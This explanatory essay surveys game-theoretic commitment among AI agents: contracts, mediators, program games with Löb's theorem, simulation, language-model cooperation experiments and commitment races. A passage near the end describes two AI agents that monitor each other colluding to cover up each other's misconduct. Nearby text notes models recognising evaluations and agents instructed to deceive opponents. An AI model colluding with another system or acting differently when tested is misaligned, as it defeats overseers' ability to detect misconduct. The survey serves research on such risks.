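Such one-sided promises may fail when both agents have to change their behaviour. According to Tewolde and colleagues, Jackson and Wilkie showed in 2005 that letting each player separately bind itself to side payments does not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

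An example with the payoffs used earlier suggests why. Suppose agents A and B each bind themselves to pay the other 2.1 for cooperating. Both would then cooperate, the payments would cancel out, and each would get 3. But A can do better by instead promising B 1.1 if B cooperates while A defects, and 4 if A cooperates. The promise of 4 only ensures that A will defect. B now gets 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. A gets 5 − 1.1 = 3.9, which is more than the 3 it would get if both cooperated under the original promises. Those promises are therefore unstable, because each agent can gain by changing its own commitment.

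A contract can avoid this by taking effect only if both agents accept it. In the formal models, a contract is an agreed transfer of reward that depends on what the agents do. Suppose A and B agree that if one defects while the other cooperates, the defector must transfer 3 units of reward to the cooperator.

| Prisoner's Dilemma with a contract | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
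| **Defect** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

The contract creates no new reward, since the payoffs in each cell have the same sum as before. But it makes cooperating better for each agent whatever the other does, and when both cooperate, neither pays the other. If one agent holds out for the 3.9, the other may refuse to sign, which leaves both in the original game with 1 each. Such contracts require a reward that one agent can transfer to another. Tewolde and colleagues note that something its owner is emotionally attached to may not have similar value for the recipient.

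A mediator can secure cooperation without transfers. It is a third party that acts for every agent that delegates to it, following a plan that all the agents know in advance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator could cooperate on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. If the other agent delegates, delegating yields a payoff of 3, while staying out and defecting yields 1. If the other agent stays out, delegating yields the same payoff as defecting. An agent therefore never does worse by delegating, and once it has delegated, it has no choice left to reconsider.

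Tewolde and colleagues prove that if all players prefer an outcome to some Nash equilibrium of the original game, contracts and mediators can support that outcome's payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Repetition can do the same if further rounds are likely enough, and so can reputation if agents know what their partners did in the past and with whom. The proof uses strategies like permanent retaliation, in which any departure from the agreed path returns everyone to the worse equilibrium. The result does not guarantee that agents will find the better outcome, because rejecting every contract and defecting remains an equilibrium.

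### Language models under enforced agreements

Language-model agents could already reason about simple penalties in 2024. In *Get It Cooperating*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) let GPT-4 agents propose contracts, and the program then collected the payments the contracts specified. In their worked example, an agent earns $20 by keeping an agreement on prices and $30 by breaking it, so a $15 penalty makes breaking it the worse choice. The agents soon reached mutual cooperation in a simple Prisoner's Dilemma, but did less well in a game about harvesting apples that grow back more slowly when few are left nearby. Contracts made the apples last 18 rounds on average instead of 13 and raised rewards by a third, but the researchers ran each version only five times. Giving the agents more freedom over the terms made their results worse.

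In CoopEval, a much larger comparison, Tewolde and colleagues tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in four games. Two were the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player game about contributing to a common fund. The third was the trust game, in which one player can invest and the other can keep the proceeds. The fourth was the traveller's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points and matched the models in all possible combinations. In the tests of mediators and contracts, each agent wrote a proposal, the agents voted, and each then decided whether to accept the winning proposal.

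The scores below run from 0, when everyone defects, to 1, when everyone cooperates. The right-hand column comes from a simulation in which better-scoring models become more common over 1,000 steps.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partners' own actions only | 0.32 | not calculated |
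| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

All these mechanisms can in theory support full cooperation, so the differences come from how well the models used them. Each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another. If players retaliate permanently against defection, a 50 per cent chance is enough to sustain full cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the common-fund game, and 62.5 per cent is enough in the trust game. Selection helped because it removed models that played badly. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, scored only 0.24 with mediators, partly because it often failed to delegate when delegating was clearly its best move.

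The models were bad at using reputation. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. They also cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, contrary to the theory of repeated games. In repeated play with one partner, changing the chance of another round between 70 and 90 per cent made little difference to cooperation. That fits the theory, since all these values are above the threshold needed to sustain cooperation.

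Contracts did well partly because one good proposal was enough for everyone. In the common-fund game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts would have made cooperation at least as good for an agent as any other choice, whatever the others did. The trust game was harder, and most models achieved this with only half to two thirds of their proposals.

CoopEval is good evidence that enforcement changes what language models do. It is weaker evidence that only enforcement does, because the agents had no chance to make promises in the games without a mechanism. Agents also couldn't accept a contract and then withhold the payment, because the program made the transfer. Testing whether models keep a contract they are free to break requires a different kind of experiment, such as ContractSim.

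### Promises in a trading game

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, studied promises that agents could break. Two copies of the same model cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares. Each move costs a chip of the square's colour. One player has only red chips and the other only blue, apart from two green chips each. A player that reaches the far corner gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left. The players can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but either can refuse when the time comes, which saves it 5 points.

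Across six models, players failed to honour 32 per cent of these promises. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B, a small model from Alibaba. Some of these breaches were not reversions, because the player had no chip of the right colour left.

Haiku's record counts against the view that only enforcement binds. But players did have an incentive to pay, since one that refused might lose its partner's help for the rest of the crossing. A single average also hides large differences between models. A counterpart that trusted every agent equally would do well against Haiku and badly against Qwen-3-30B.

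Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate contracts before the first move. In one version, the players agreed on which squares each would pay for, a judge model turned the agreement into structured data, and both players had to approve the result. The program made the payments automatically, and a player that lacked the necessary chip scored zero for the whole game. In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and each turn the judge read the whole negotiation and decided whether the agreement covered the proposed move.

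Coded contracts raised the players' combined reward from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. Contracts in ordinary language were less successful. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both players finished in 61 per cent of games without a contract, 79 per cent with a coded contract and 46 per cent with one in ordinary language.

Wyse and colleagues found the judge highly accurate, so bad judging does not seem to explain this. The agreements were also about equally generous, with players agreeing on about 2.6 squares per game under either kind of contract. That was fewer than the four they needed, so they had to keep trading. With ordinary-language contracts, they made only 1.4 further offers per game, compared with 3.0 under coded ones. When they turned down a trade, they cited the existing contract 94 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent under coded contracts.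 They apparently treated the loosely worded contracts as covering more than they did.

Enforcement also did not ensure that both sides gained. On boards where only one player needed help, coded contracts raised that player's average reward by 68 per cent but did not significantly change the stronger player's. The stronger player could have asked for something in return, but the models often settled for an equal number of squares each. Wyse and colleagues ran most models only once per board. They also left renegotiation for future work, so the experiment does not show whether enforced contracts would remain in force if both players wanted to change them.

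### Commitments among many agents

Enforcement can also help when agents mainly need reassurance about one another. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated a bank with 15 depositors who decide over 12 rounds whether to withdraw their money. Withdrawals force the bank to sell assets at a discount, so a depositor who expects others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw first. When depositors had no way to commit, the bank failed in 77 per cent of runs across seven models.

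Failures fell to 26 per cent when depositors could form a coalition whose members had to keep their money in the bank but could leave the coalition after giving notice. This worked better than an arrangement in which the bank paid depositors for promises they could not take back, so the strictest commitment was not the most effective. The two arrangements also differed in who organised them and in what participants could see, so it is hard to tell how much the right to leave contributed.

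In a simulation of lenders deciding whether to renew a loan, unpaid agreements organised by the borrower did best. Fu and colleagues found that in the successful cases, many agents committed early, before the first withdrawals or demands for repayment had given the others a reason to follow.

### Learning when to commit

The language models in these experiments worked out what to sign from a description of the rules. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used agents that start without such knowledge and learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning). In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the other proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If all commit, the environment carries out the plan; otherwise, each agent chooses its action freely.

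An agent has to learn what to propose, when to commit and what to do if there is no agreement. Zhu and colleagues' method adjusts an agent's proposals partly based on how they affect the other agents' willingness to commit. One version also penalises proposals that would leave any agent worse off than if everyone had acted independently.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose mutual cooperation and commit to it almost every time. Without a joint commitment, the same agents learned never to cooperate. This is close to a pure case of only enforcement binding, which is unsurprising because the training rewarded each agent only for its own payoff. The agents also learned to reject plans under which they would cooperate while the other defected, but they accepted the reverse.

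In this experiment, agents that were allowed to make contracts transferring reward soon settled into mutual defection because they never found a contract that both would accept. In CoopEval, where language models wrote the proposals, contracts had the highest average score. Enforcement is of little use to agents that cannot find suitable terms, and language models have an advantage in finding such terms because they can understand a description of the game before they play it.

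Zhu and colleagues also tested a game in which any action that gives one agent 2 takes 1 from the other. No single round can benefit both, so a commitment that lasts for one round is useless. But if they take turns, each gains 0.5 per round on average. The agents learned to take turns once they could commit to several rounds at a time. Without such a commitment, an agent that had just received its 2 would have had no reason to accept a loss of 1 in the next round.

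### Real deals and legal responsibility

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded real goods, including a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. In December 2025, the company interviewed 69 of its employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and gave each a Claude agent with a budget of $100. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's internal messaging system without consulting the people they represented. In the version of the market whose deals took effect, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

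The experiment shows that agents can reach agreements in ordinary language without a fixed negotiating procedure. Participants rated the deals as fair on average. In parallel markets, agents based on a weaker model got worse prices. The same item sold for $3.64 more on average when the stronger model was selling it. The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice the disadvantage.

Project Deal does not show whether agents would keep such agreements. The employees exchanged the goods in person, with colleagues they would see again. Anthropic settled the money by adding each person's sales to a gift card and subtracting their purchases, so no agent had to decide whether to deliver after receiving a buyer's payment. Anthropic does not report testing what would happen if someone backed out.

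An agent may also agree to something that the person it represents does not want. One participant in Project Deal ended up with the same snowboard he already owned. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a later book-trading experiment among employees, agents interviewed people for about five minutes and then ranked the books for them. Given two books, agent and person agreed on which was better 61 per cent of the time. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but guessing would achieve 50 per cent.

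Whether a person is bound by a deal that an AI agent makes on their behalf depends on the law. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly all US states have adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if nobody has reviewed the terms. Anthropic's statement that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet" is therefore too strong if it means that no existing law applies. However, the Act leaves open many questions about agents that misunderstand their users or exceed their instructions.

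For human representatives, the legal answer usually depends on what authority they had. The French technology site Clubic points to the mandate in the French Civil Code, by which one person authorizes another to act in their name. The representative may not exceed that authority. An AI agent is not a legal person, so these rules do not apply to it directly. But Clubic, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has considered having users sign a document that sets out an agent's task and the rules it must follow.

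Such a document would help a court decide who should pay for a breach. The agent owns nothing a court could take, so the penalty has to fall on its user or the company that operates it. The penalty will deter breach only if the user or company can control what the agent does, or if the agent takes their losses into account when it re-plans. Before relying on the threat of a lawsuit, a seller dealing with an unfamiliar agent would also need to know whom the agent represents and what it has authority to promise.

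## The view that programs others can read will bind

A seller who could read an unfamiliar agent's code, and be sure that this code would run, might not need to know whom to sue, because the code would show what the agent does once it has the goods. Game theorists study this possibility through program games, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. In a program game, each player submits a computer program, which receives the other players' code as input and then acts for the player.

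A program equilibrium is a set of such programs in which no player gains by submitting a different one. It can produce outcomes that the original game cannot, because changing your program may change what the other program does. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that switches to defecting against a cooperator gets 5 instead of 3. In a program game, the cooperator's program may detect the switch and defect too, so the first agent gets only 1.

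Readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual defection remains stable. If one player submits a program that always defects, the other can do no better than defect as well. More generally, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that any stable combination of fixed actions in the original game stays stable when players choose programs.

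### Cooperating only with a copy

Tennenholtz's program compares the other program's text with its own and cooperates if the two match, but defects if they don't. Two copies therefore cooperate and get 3 each, while a player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1.

This program doesn't have to predict what the other one would do, but it is very brittle. If two companies write the same rule in slightly different code, even if only a variable name differs, their programs defect against each other. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, cite earlier researchers who considered the test too fragile for practical use.

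### Cooperating after finding a proof

Critch and colleagues study a more flexible program called DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, at most *k* characters long, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no other program can exploit DUPOC, because it cooperates only when the other program will too.

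Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough. This is hard to foresee, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so the search seems bound to be circular and run out of space. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do, around 95 per cent guessed that they would defect.

The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. If a proof system can prove "if C is provable, then C is true", the theorem says that it can prove C itself. Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate. The condition holds, because if a proof of C exists, the programs will find it and cooperate. The argument then goes as follows:

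1. Logicians can construct a sentence L that refers to itself and means "If L is provable, then both programs cooperate."
2. Suppose L is provable. The proof system can check the proof, so it can also prove that L is provable. Combining that with L gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. The programs would find this proof and cooperate. So if L is provable, both programs cooperate.
4. But that is exactly what L claims, so the reasoning up to this point is a proof of L. Since L is provable, both programs cooperate.

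The original theorem does not limit the length of proofs. Critch published a version in 2019 that does, and it applies once *k* is large enough.

DUPOC can cooperate with programs that look nothing like it if their cooperation is easy enough to prove. It defects against "spaghetti code" that it cannot analyse, even if that code would have cooperated, so programmers who want DUPOC's cooperation have a reason to write readable code.

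Searching through every possible proof would take far too long on a real computer. Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search does not affect the result, so a program can try the most promising proofs first. If the first candidate were the proof that two DUPOCs cooperate, both programs would finish in a fraction of a second. An agent could also send a proof with its code, so that its counterpart would only have to check it.

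### Small changes that reverse the outcome

Critch and colleagues also describe CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. If *k* is large, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other because, by Löb's theorem, each finds a proof that the other will defect. This happens even though CUPOD sounds more generous than DUPOC and can never exploit another program.

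If CUPOD can only search proofs of up to ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short. Raising the limit to a billion characters lets it find the proof and defect. An agent that cooperates only because it has not yet understood its counterpart may therefore stop cooperating when it can read more of the counterpart's code. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first move from CUPOD-like policies to DUPOC-like ones.

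They conjectured that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved this for a proof system that treats the two actions symmetrically. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns DUPOC into CUPOD, and any proof into an equally long proof about the swapped programs. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. DUPOC cannot be the one that cooperates, because then CUPOD would be exploiting it. With the payoffs used here, DUPOC gets 5 and CUPOD gets 0.

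Specialists can get these outcomes wrong too. One of Critch and colleagues' programs defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects". As an easy exercise, they asked what happens when it meets a program that always cooperates, and answered that both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues refuted this using Löb's theorem. A proof that the program defects would also prove the "if" statement, which is trivially true when the program doesn't cooperate. The same circular reasoning then leads the program to defect. For some other pairs of programs, nobody knows the outcome, because one program would have to prove that the other's search will fail, and that proof may be too long to find.

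### Copying a simulated run

In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that needs no proofs. With a small probability *e*, it cooperates outright. Otherwise it runs the other program, with its own code as that program's input, and copies the resulting action.

When two copies of this program meet, each simulates the other, the simulated copy may run its own simulation, and so on. Each run has a chance *e* of cooperating outright and ending the chain, so a chain contains 1/*e* runs on average, or ten if *e* is 0.1. The last run cooperates and every earlier run copies that action, so both programs always cooperate and each gets 3.

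Against this program, one that always defects gets 5 with probability *e* and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4*e*. This beats 3 only if *e* is above 1/2. However, a program that defects only occasionally is harder to deter. Suppose a rival defects with probability *d*. The copying program then defects with probability (1 − *e*)*d*, and the rival's average payoff is

3 + (3*e* − 1)*d* − (1 − *e*)*d*².

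When *d* is small, the last term hardly matters. The rival gains 2 each time it defects, because it gets 5 instead of 3, and loses 3 each time the copying program defects, because it gets 0 instead of 3. Since the copying program defects only 1 − *e* times as often as the rival, the rival gains from occasional defection if 2 is more than 3(1 − *e*), that is, if *e* is above 1/3.

At *e* = 0.4, for example, a constant defector averages only 2.6, but a program that defects one time in six averages about 3.02. No rate of defection earns the rival more than 3 as long as *e* is at most 1/3. With a lower *e*, defection is punished more reliably, but the simulations run longer.

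The copying program also avoids the ambiguity of "I will if you will, and I won't if you won't", because its small chance of cooperating outright resolves it in favour of cooperation.

### Too many stable outcomes

Kalai and colleagues proved in 2010 that conditional commitments can support a very wide range of outcomes. Game theorists call such a result a folk theorem, after a similar one about repeated games. Bastianello and Ismail prove a simple two-player version, in which a combination of actions can be an equilibrium if and only if each player gets at least its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other does.

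In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can guarantee itself 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection therefore qualify, but an outcome that leaves one agent with 0 does not. If programs can also choose at random, very unequal outcomes become possible. Suppose B's program defects 60 per cent of the time against one particular program that always cooperates with it, and always defects against any other. If A submits that program, A gets 1.2 on average and B gets 4.2. If A submits any other, A gets at most 1. If A's program cooperates only with B's program, neither agent can gain by changing programs.

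The same applies to extortion. In the earlier example, a lawsuit costs the target 10 and the threatener 3. The threatener can guarantee itself 0 by not suing, but the target can guarantee itself only −10, because the threatener could sue whatever the target did. Programs can therefore support any payment from 0 to 10, so a demand for 9 can succeed as well as a demand for 4. Backward induction and Gauthier's test both ruled this threat out, but a program that sues automatically makes it credible.

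A target can also submit a program that refuses to pay no matter what program it reads, and the agent's best response to that program is not to sue. The folk theorem does not predict which of these equilibria will occur. If one side's program sues everyone who pays less than 9 and the other side's program pays at most 4, they end up in court. This is one reason some researchers propose programs that can renegotiate.

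Larger groups have even more equilibria. Bastianello and Ismail point out that with four or more players, every combination of actions can be an equilibrium if a failure to agree gives everyone the worst payoff in the game. This includes combinations in which a player gets less than it could otherwise guarantee itself. They therefore also study a stricter test, which requires that no group of players can gain by changing its commitments together.

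### Paying to simulate the other player

The discussion so far has assumed that reading the other program is free. In the earlier example of Alice and the company that offers to manage her savings, Alice could pay $7,000 to simulate the company's AI first. Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation, if it is cheap enough, can make both players better off in a large class of games where lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation.

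Lowering the price of simulation does not make Alice simulate more often. If it cost $1,000, she would still simulate five times out of six, because that rate keeps the company indifferent between cooperating and defecting. But the company would instruct its AI to defect only 1 per cent of the time instead of 7 per cent, and Alice's average gain would rise from $16,250 to $23,750.

Being able to read the other player can also be a handicap. In Chicken, a driver who always sees the other's choice first ends up swerving. Simulation can even prevent a deal that both sides want. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, two partners could start a successful company, and one of them would then protect his share of the profit with a password. If the other can easily simulate his choice of password, she can steal the money. He foresees this and refuses to start the company.

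These results assume that a simulation reveals exactly what the program will do. If the program uses unpredictable random numbers, a simulation can reveal the probability of each action but not which one the program will take. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can eliminate the benefit of simulation. In its example, Alice can lend Bob $100,000. If Bob's robot cooperates, each of them gains $20,000, and if it defects, Bob takes the $100,000. Alice can pay $2,000 to learn how likely the robot is to cooperate.

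Bob could submit a robot that always cooperates, but he does better with one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time, because Alice will still lend after simulating it. He can lower the rate to about 83 per cent, where lending brings Alice nothing on average. She will still lend, because she cannot recover the $2,000 she spent on the simulation. She foresees this, so she does not pay to simulate, and the deal falls through.

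Alice fails here because she re-plans. Kovařík and colleagues assume that after simulating she does whatever is then best for her. If she could commit to lending only to a robot that always cooperates, Bob would have a reason to submit one. Oesterheld's program avoids the problem because it copies an action from a simulated run instead of choosing the best response to a probability. A rival that defects more often therefore faces more defection in return.

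Having a good alternative to full trust can also protect Alice. Suppose she can lend on safer terms that give each side $10,000 if the robot cooperates and cost her only $25,000 if it defects, and the robot cannot tell which terms she has chosen. Bob's robot then has to cooperate about 88 per cent of the time, or she will switch to the safer terms. At that rate, full trust earns her nearly $6,000 on average, which is enough to cover the cost of simulation. Kovařík and colleagues show that both players can profit in this situation if simulation is cheap enough. They also prove that this kind of simulation never helps when the robot sees Alice's move before choosing its own, as a supplier does when it is paid in advance.

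### Whether the submitted program is the one that acts

A program game rules out re-planning, because nobody chooses again after submitting a program. For AI agents, that assumes away most of the problem. Suppose the prepaid supplier shows the buyer a program that ships the goods as soon as payment arrives. Once the buyer has read the program and paid, the supplier's operator can replace it with one that keeps the money, so the temptation is the same as before. In their work on simulation, Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that the other party might supply fake code or change the code after sharing it.

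Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can always replace their programs with ones that act differently but look the same to the other side. They prove that the stable outcomes are then exactly those of the original game, leaving aside random choices between programs. A player who makes such a replacement changes its own action without changing the other program's response, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma it does better by defecting, just as it would if neither player could read the other's program.

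Testing a program instead of reading it leaves a similar gap. If a buyer tests an agent in ten situations, the agent's operator can change what it does in every other situation without affecting the results. As with simulation, the agent must not be able to tell the test from a real deal. Duclaux and colleagues connect this requirement to the concern that AI models can recognise when someone is evaluating them.

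Agents built on language models raise a further difficulty, because the code around the model may do little more than call the model to choose the next action. Even if an operator showed that code honestly and never changed it, a buyer would learn almost nothing about whether the goods would arrive. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, which are much harder to interpret than ordinary code. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, note that two neural networks can behave alike even though their weights look completely different. They propose having a language model write its strategy as an ordinary program that others can read.

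Even then, something has to keep the program in place, such as hardware that proves which code is running, a penalty for replacing the code, or an operator that keeps to its plan. So readable programs still need another source of commitment. They mainly let agents make commitments that depend on one another in precise ways.

### Language models that read and write strategies

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models can understand such programs. They collected 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked twelve models whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. In a harder version, they replaced the names in the code with random strings. The table shows accuracy for some of the models. All except o4-mini were told to reason step by step.

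| Model | Original code | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The better models evidently relied more on how the code works than on revealing names such as "Tit for Tat". They made more mistakes with strategies that used random choices. Newer models may well do better, but the task was easier than checking a real counterpart, because the strategies' programmers were not trying to mislead the reader and the models did not have to predict what a strategy would do to an opponent it could exploit.

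Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, write programs to play against each other. Some agents had instructions to maximise their own payoff. Others had to do so without deception or exploitation, and a third group could deceive their opponents where this helped. Each agent wrote ten programs in succession, each of which played ten rounds. Before writing a new program, an agent could see its opponent's previous one and the results so far. The programs could read each other's current code while playing.

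The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game on a grid, where taking the other player's coins hurts that player more than it helps the taker. All three types generally did best when paired with a cooperative agent. The other two types exploited cooperative agents to some extent, but the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. These results are average payoffs, so they do not show how often the programs cooperated or exploited one another.

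The experiment only weakly supports the idea that readable code produces cooperation. Programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first of the ten games, and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple strategies that responded to the opponent's past moves. Such strategies can sustain cooperation without access to code. The agents could also rewrite their programs after every game, so no program committed them for longer than ten rounds.

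Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types of agent became more common. In the coin game, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

Lin and colleagues tested their own proposal with o4-mini. The model wrote a program for one player in response to the other player's program, then did the same for the other player, and revised its code using the resulting scores and error messages. It quickly found the best outcome in three games where both players always receive the same payoff. In one of these games, each player received 11 if they coordinated well and −30 if they made the wrong combination of choices. Results were unstable in a harder game about gathering food together.

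The players in these games had no conflict of interest, so the experiment gives no evidence about exploitation. The finished programs also did not read each other. The language model took the other program into account when writing its own, but if someone had replaced the other program afterwards, the first would have carried on as before.

### Partial transparency and collusion

Real agents usually know something about each other without seeing all of each other's code. For instance, they may know that they run on the same company's model, or they may be able to send each other test questions. Duclaux and colleagues studied this with eight small programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD and programs that always cooperate or always defect. Each program got 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defected, it got 3 and the cooperator got −1.

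When the programs had full access to each other's code, both universal cooperation and universal defection were equilibria. In simulations where more successful programs became more common, every sampled population ended in full cooperation. DUPOC was important to this result, as both players used it with a probability of at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium. Adding two more programs reduced the share of populations reaching full cooperation to 97.5 per cent.

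In the experiments with partial access, each program received only probabilities for which program it was facing. It cooperated if the probability of facing a program it would normally cooperate with reached some minimum. Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that this information removed.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. When programs required a probability of 80 per cent and the information was about how the other program behaved, every equilibrium at 47 per cent transparency led to mutual defection. At 48 per cent, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50 per cent probability needed 14 per cent transparency, or 7 per cent if the information was about the structure of the code, while programs that required certainty needed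 full transparency.

These results depend on an assumption about the unsolved cases in which one program would have to prove that another's search fails. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues are mainly worried about cooperation that people do not want. Suppose a company has two AI agents check each other's work. If each would gain by reporting the other's misconduct, but both would be better off if neither did, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperation means covering for each other. The information that would let two honest traders rely on each other could help these agents collude. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that designers of such arrangements should control how much the agents can learn about each other.

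The exact thresholds should not be applied to language models, which these experiments did not include. Cheating was also easier to detect because players had only eight programs to choose from, so a player's choice might reveal that it planned to defect. Outside the experiment, someone could write a new program that produces the same signals as a cooperative one and then defects. If both players could always do this, the theorem about indistinguishable programs would apply, and knowing more about each other would not help them trade honestly or collude.

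## The view that the power to commit is itself a danger

Some researchers worry that better commitment devices could make conflict between AI agents worse, because these devices stop agents from reconsidering, and reconsidering prevents many fights. The program that demands 9 and the program that pays at most 4, for example, would not have ended up in court if either owner had been free to reconsider.

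### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. Such an agent gives in when someone has deliberately made resistance the worse option for it, and it threatens others when it expects them to give in. Kokotajlo calls these agents both cowards and bullies. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely dictate what the other does, so each wants to commit first.

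An agent can be first in the race without committing earlier in time. It will adapt to the other agent's commitment if it learns of it before making its own, but not otherwise. The race therefore rewards agents for committing when they know little about each other or about bargaining. Becoming updateless early has the same effect, since it amounts to making a great many commitments at once.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each decide, after a little thought, to punish anyone who bullies them. Their standards for what counts as bullying differ slightly, and when they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

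Both standards can be reasonable. Suppose agents A and B share ten hours of computing time. A gains 1 from each hour, while B gains 2 but can use only five hours. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each agent five hours. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. That maximum is 10 for both, so A gets about 6.7 hours and B about 3.3. If A has bound itself to the second rule and B to the first, together they demand about 11.7 hours.

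One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that software can make drastic, lasting commitments by changing its own code, and can prove them more easily than people can. He also expects some AI systems to be hard to retaliate against and to have less reason to worry about their reputation. The point about proof is doubtful if Leskelä is right that AI systems will remain opaque to one another. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on them.

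### How often both drivers commit in Chicken

Suppose that in the earlier game of Chicken each driver can secretly lock the steering wheel before setting off. A driver that has not locked its wheel then sees whether the other has, and swerves if so. Assume that if neither wheel is locked, both drivers keep to a compromise and swerve, which gives them 3 each.

If the other driver locks its wheel with probability *p*, the two choices pay on average:

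- locking: 5(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 5 − 15*p*
- waiting: 3(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 3 − 2*p*

Locking the wheel and leaving it free have the same expected payoff when *p* is 2/13, or about 15 per cent. If both drivers lock at that rate, neither gains by changing, so this is the symmetric equilibrium. Both lock, and therefore crash, in (2/13)², or about 2.4 per cent, of plays. Each driver gets 2.69 on average, compared with 3 if nobody could lock a wheel.

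If a crash costs each driver *L* instead of 10, the probability of locking becomes 2/(*L* + 3).

| Payoff from a crash | Chance that each driver locks | Chance of a crash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 1.9% | 0.04% | 2.96 |
| −10 | 15.4% | 2.4% | 2.69 |
| −5 | 25% | 6.3% | 2.50 |
| −1 | 50% | 25% | 2.00 |

When crashes are less harmful, both drivers risk them more often and end up worse off. Companies that lose little when a negotiation between their agents collapses should therefore expect more collapses.

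The game also has two equilibria without crashes, in which one driver always locks its wheel and the other never does. The drivers get 5 and 1, but they need some way to know which of them is to lock.

These figures probably understate the danger that worries Kokotajlo, because they come from an equilibrium in which each driver correctly estimates how often the other commits. If each put the other's chance of locking at 10 per cent, both would lock and they would crash every time. Agents that commit before they have learned much about each other are likely to make such errors, and two copies of the same model may well make the same error.

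### Why bargainers make incompatible demands

*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) was the first paper to formalise Schelling's ideas about these struggles. Two bargainers each demand a share at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each bargainer learns how much it would lose by backing down, but not how much the other would lose, and then decides whether to back down. *Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (Dutta, 2011) analyses a simple version in which a bargainer finds that it would lose either nothing by backing down or too much to do it.

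Suppose the bargainers are dividing 100, and each has a 40 per cent chance of finding that it cannot afford to back down. If both demand 50, they get 50 each. Now let one of them demand 75 instead:
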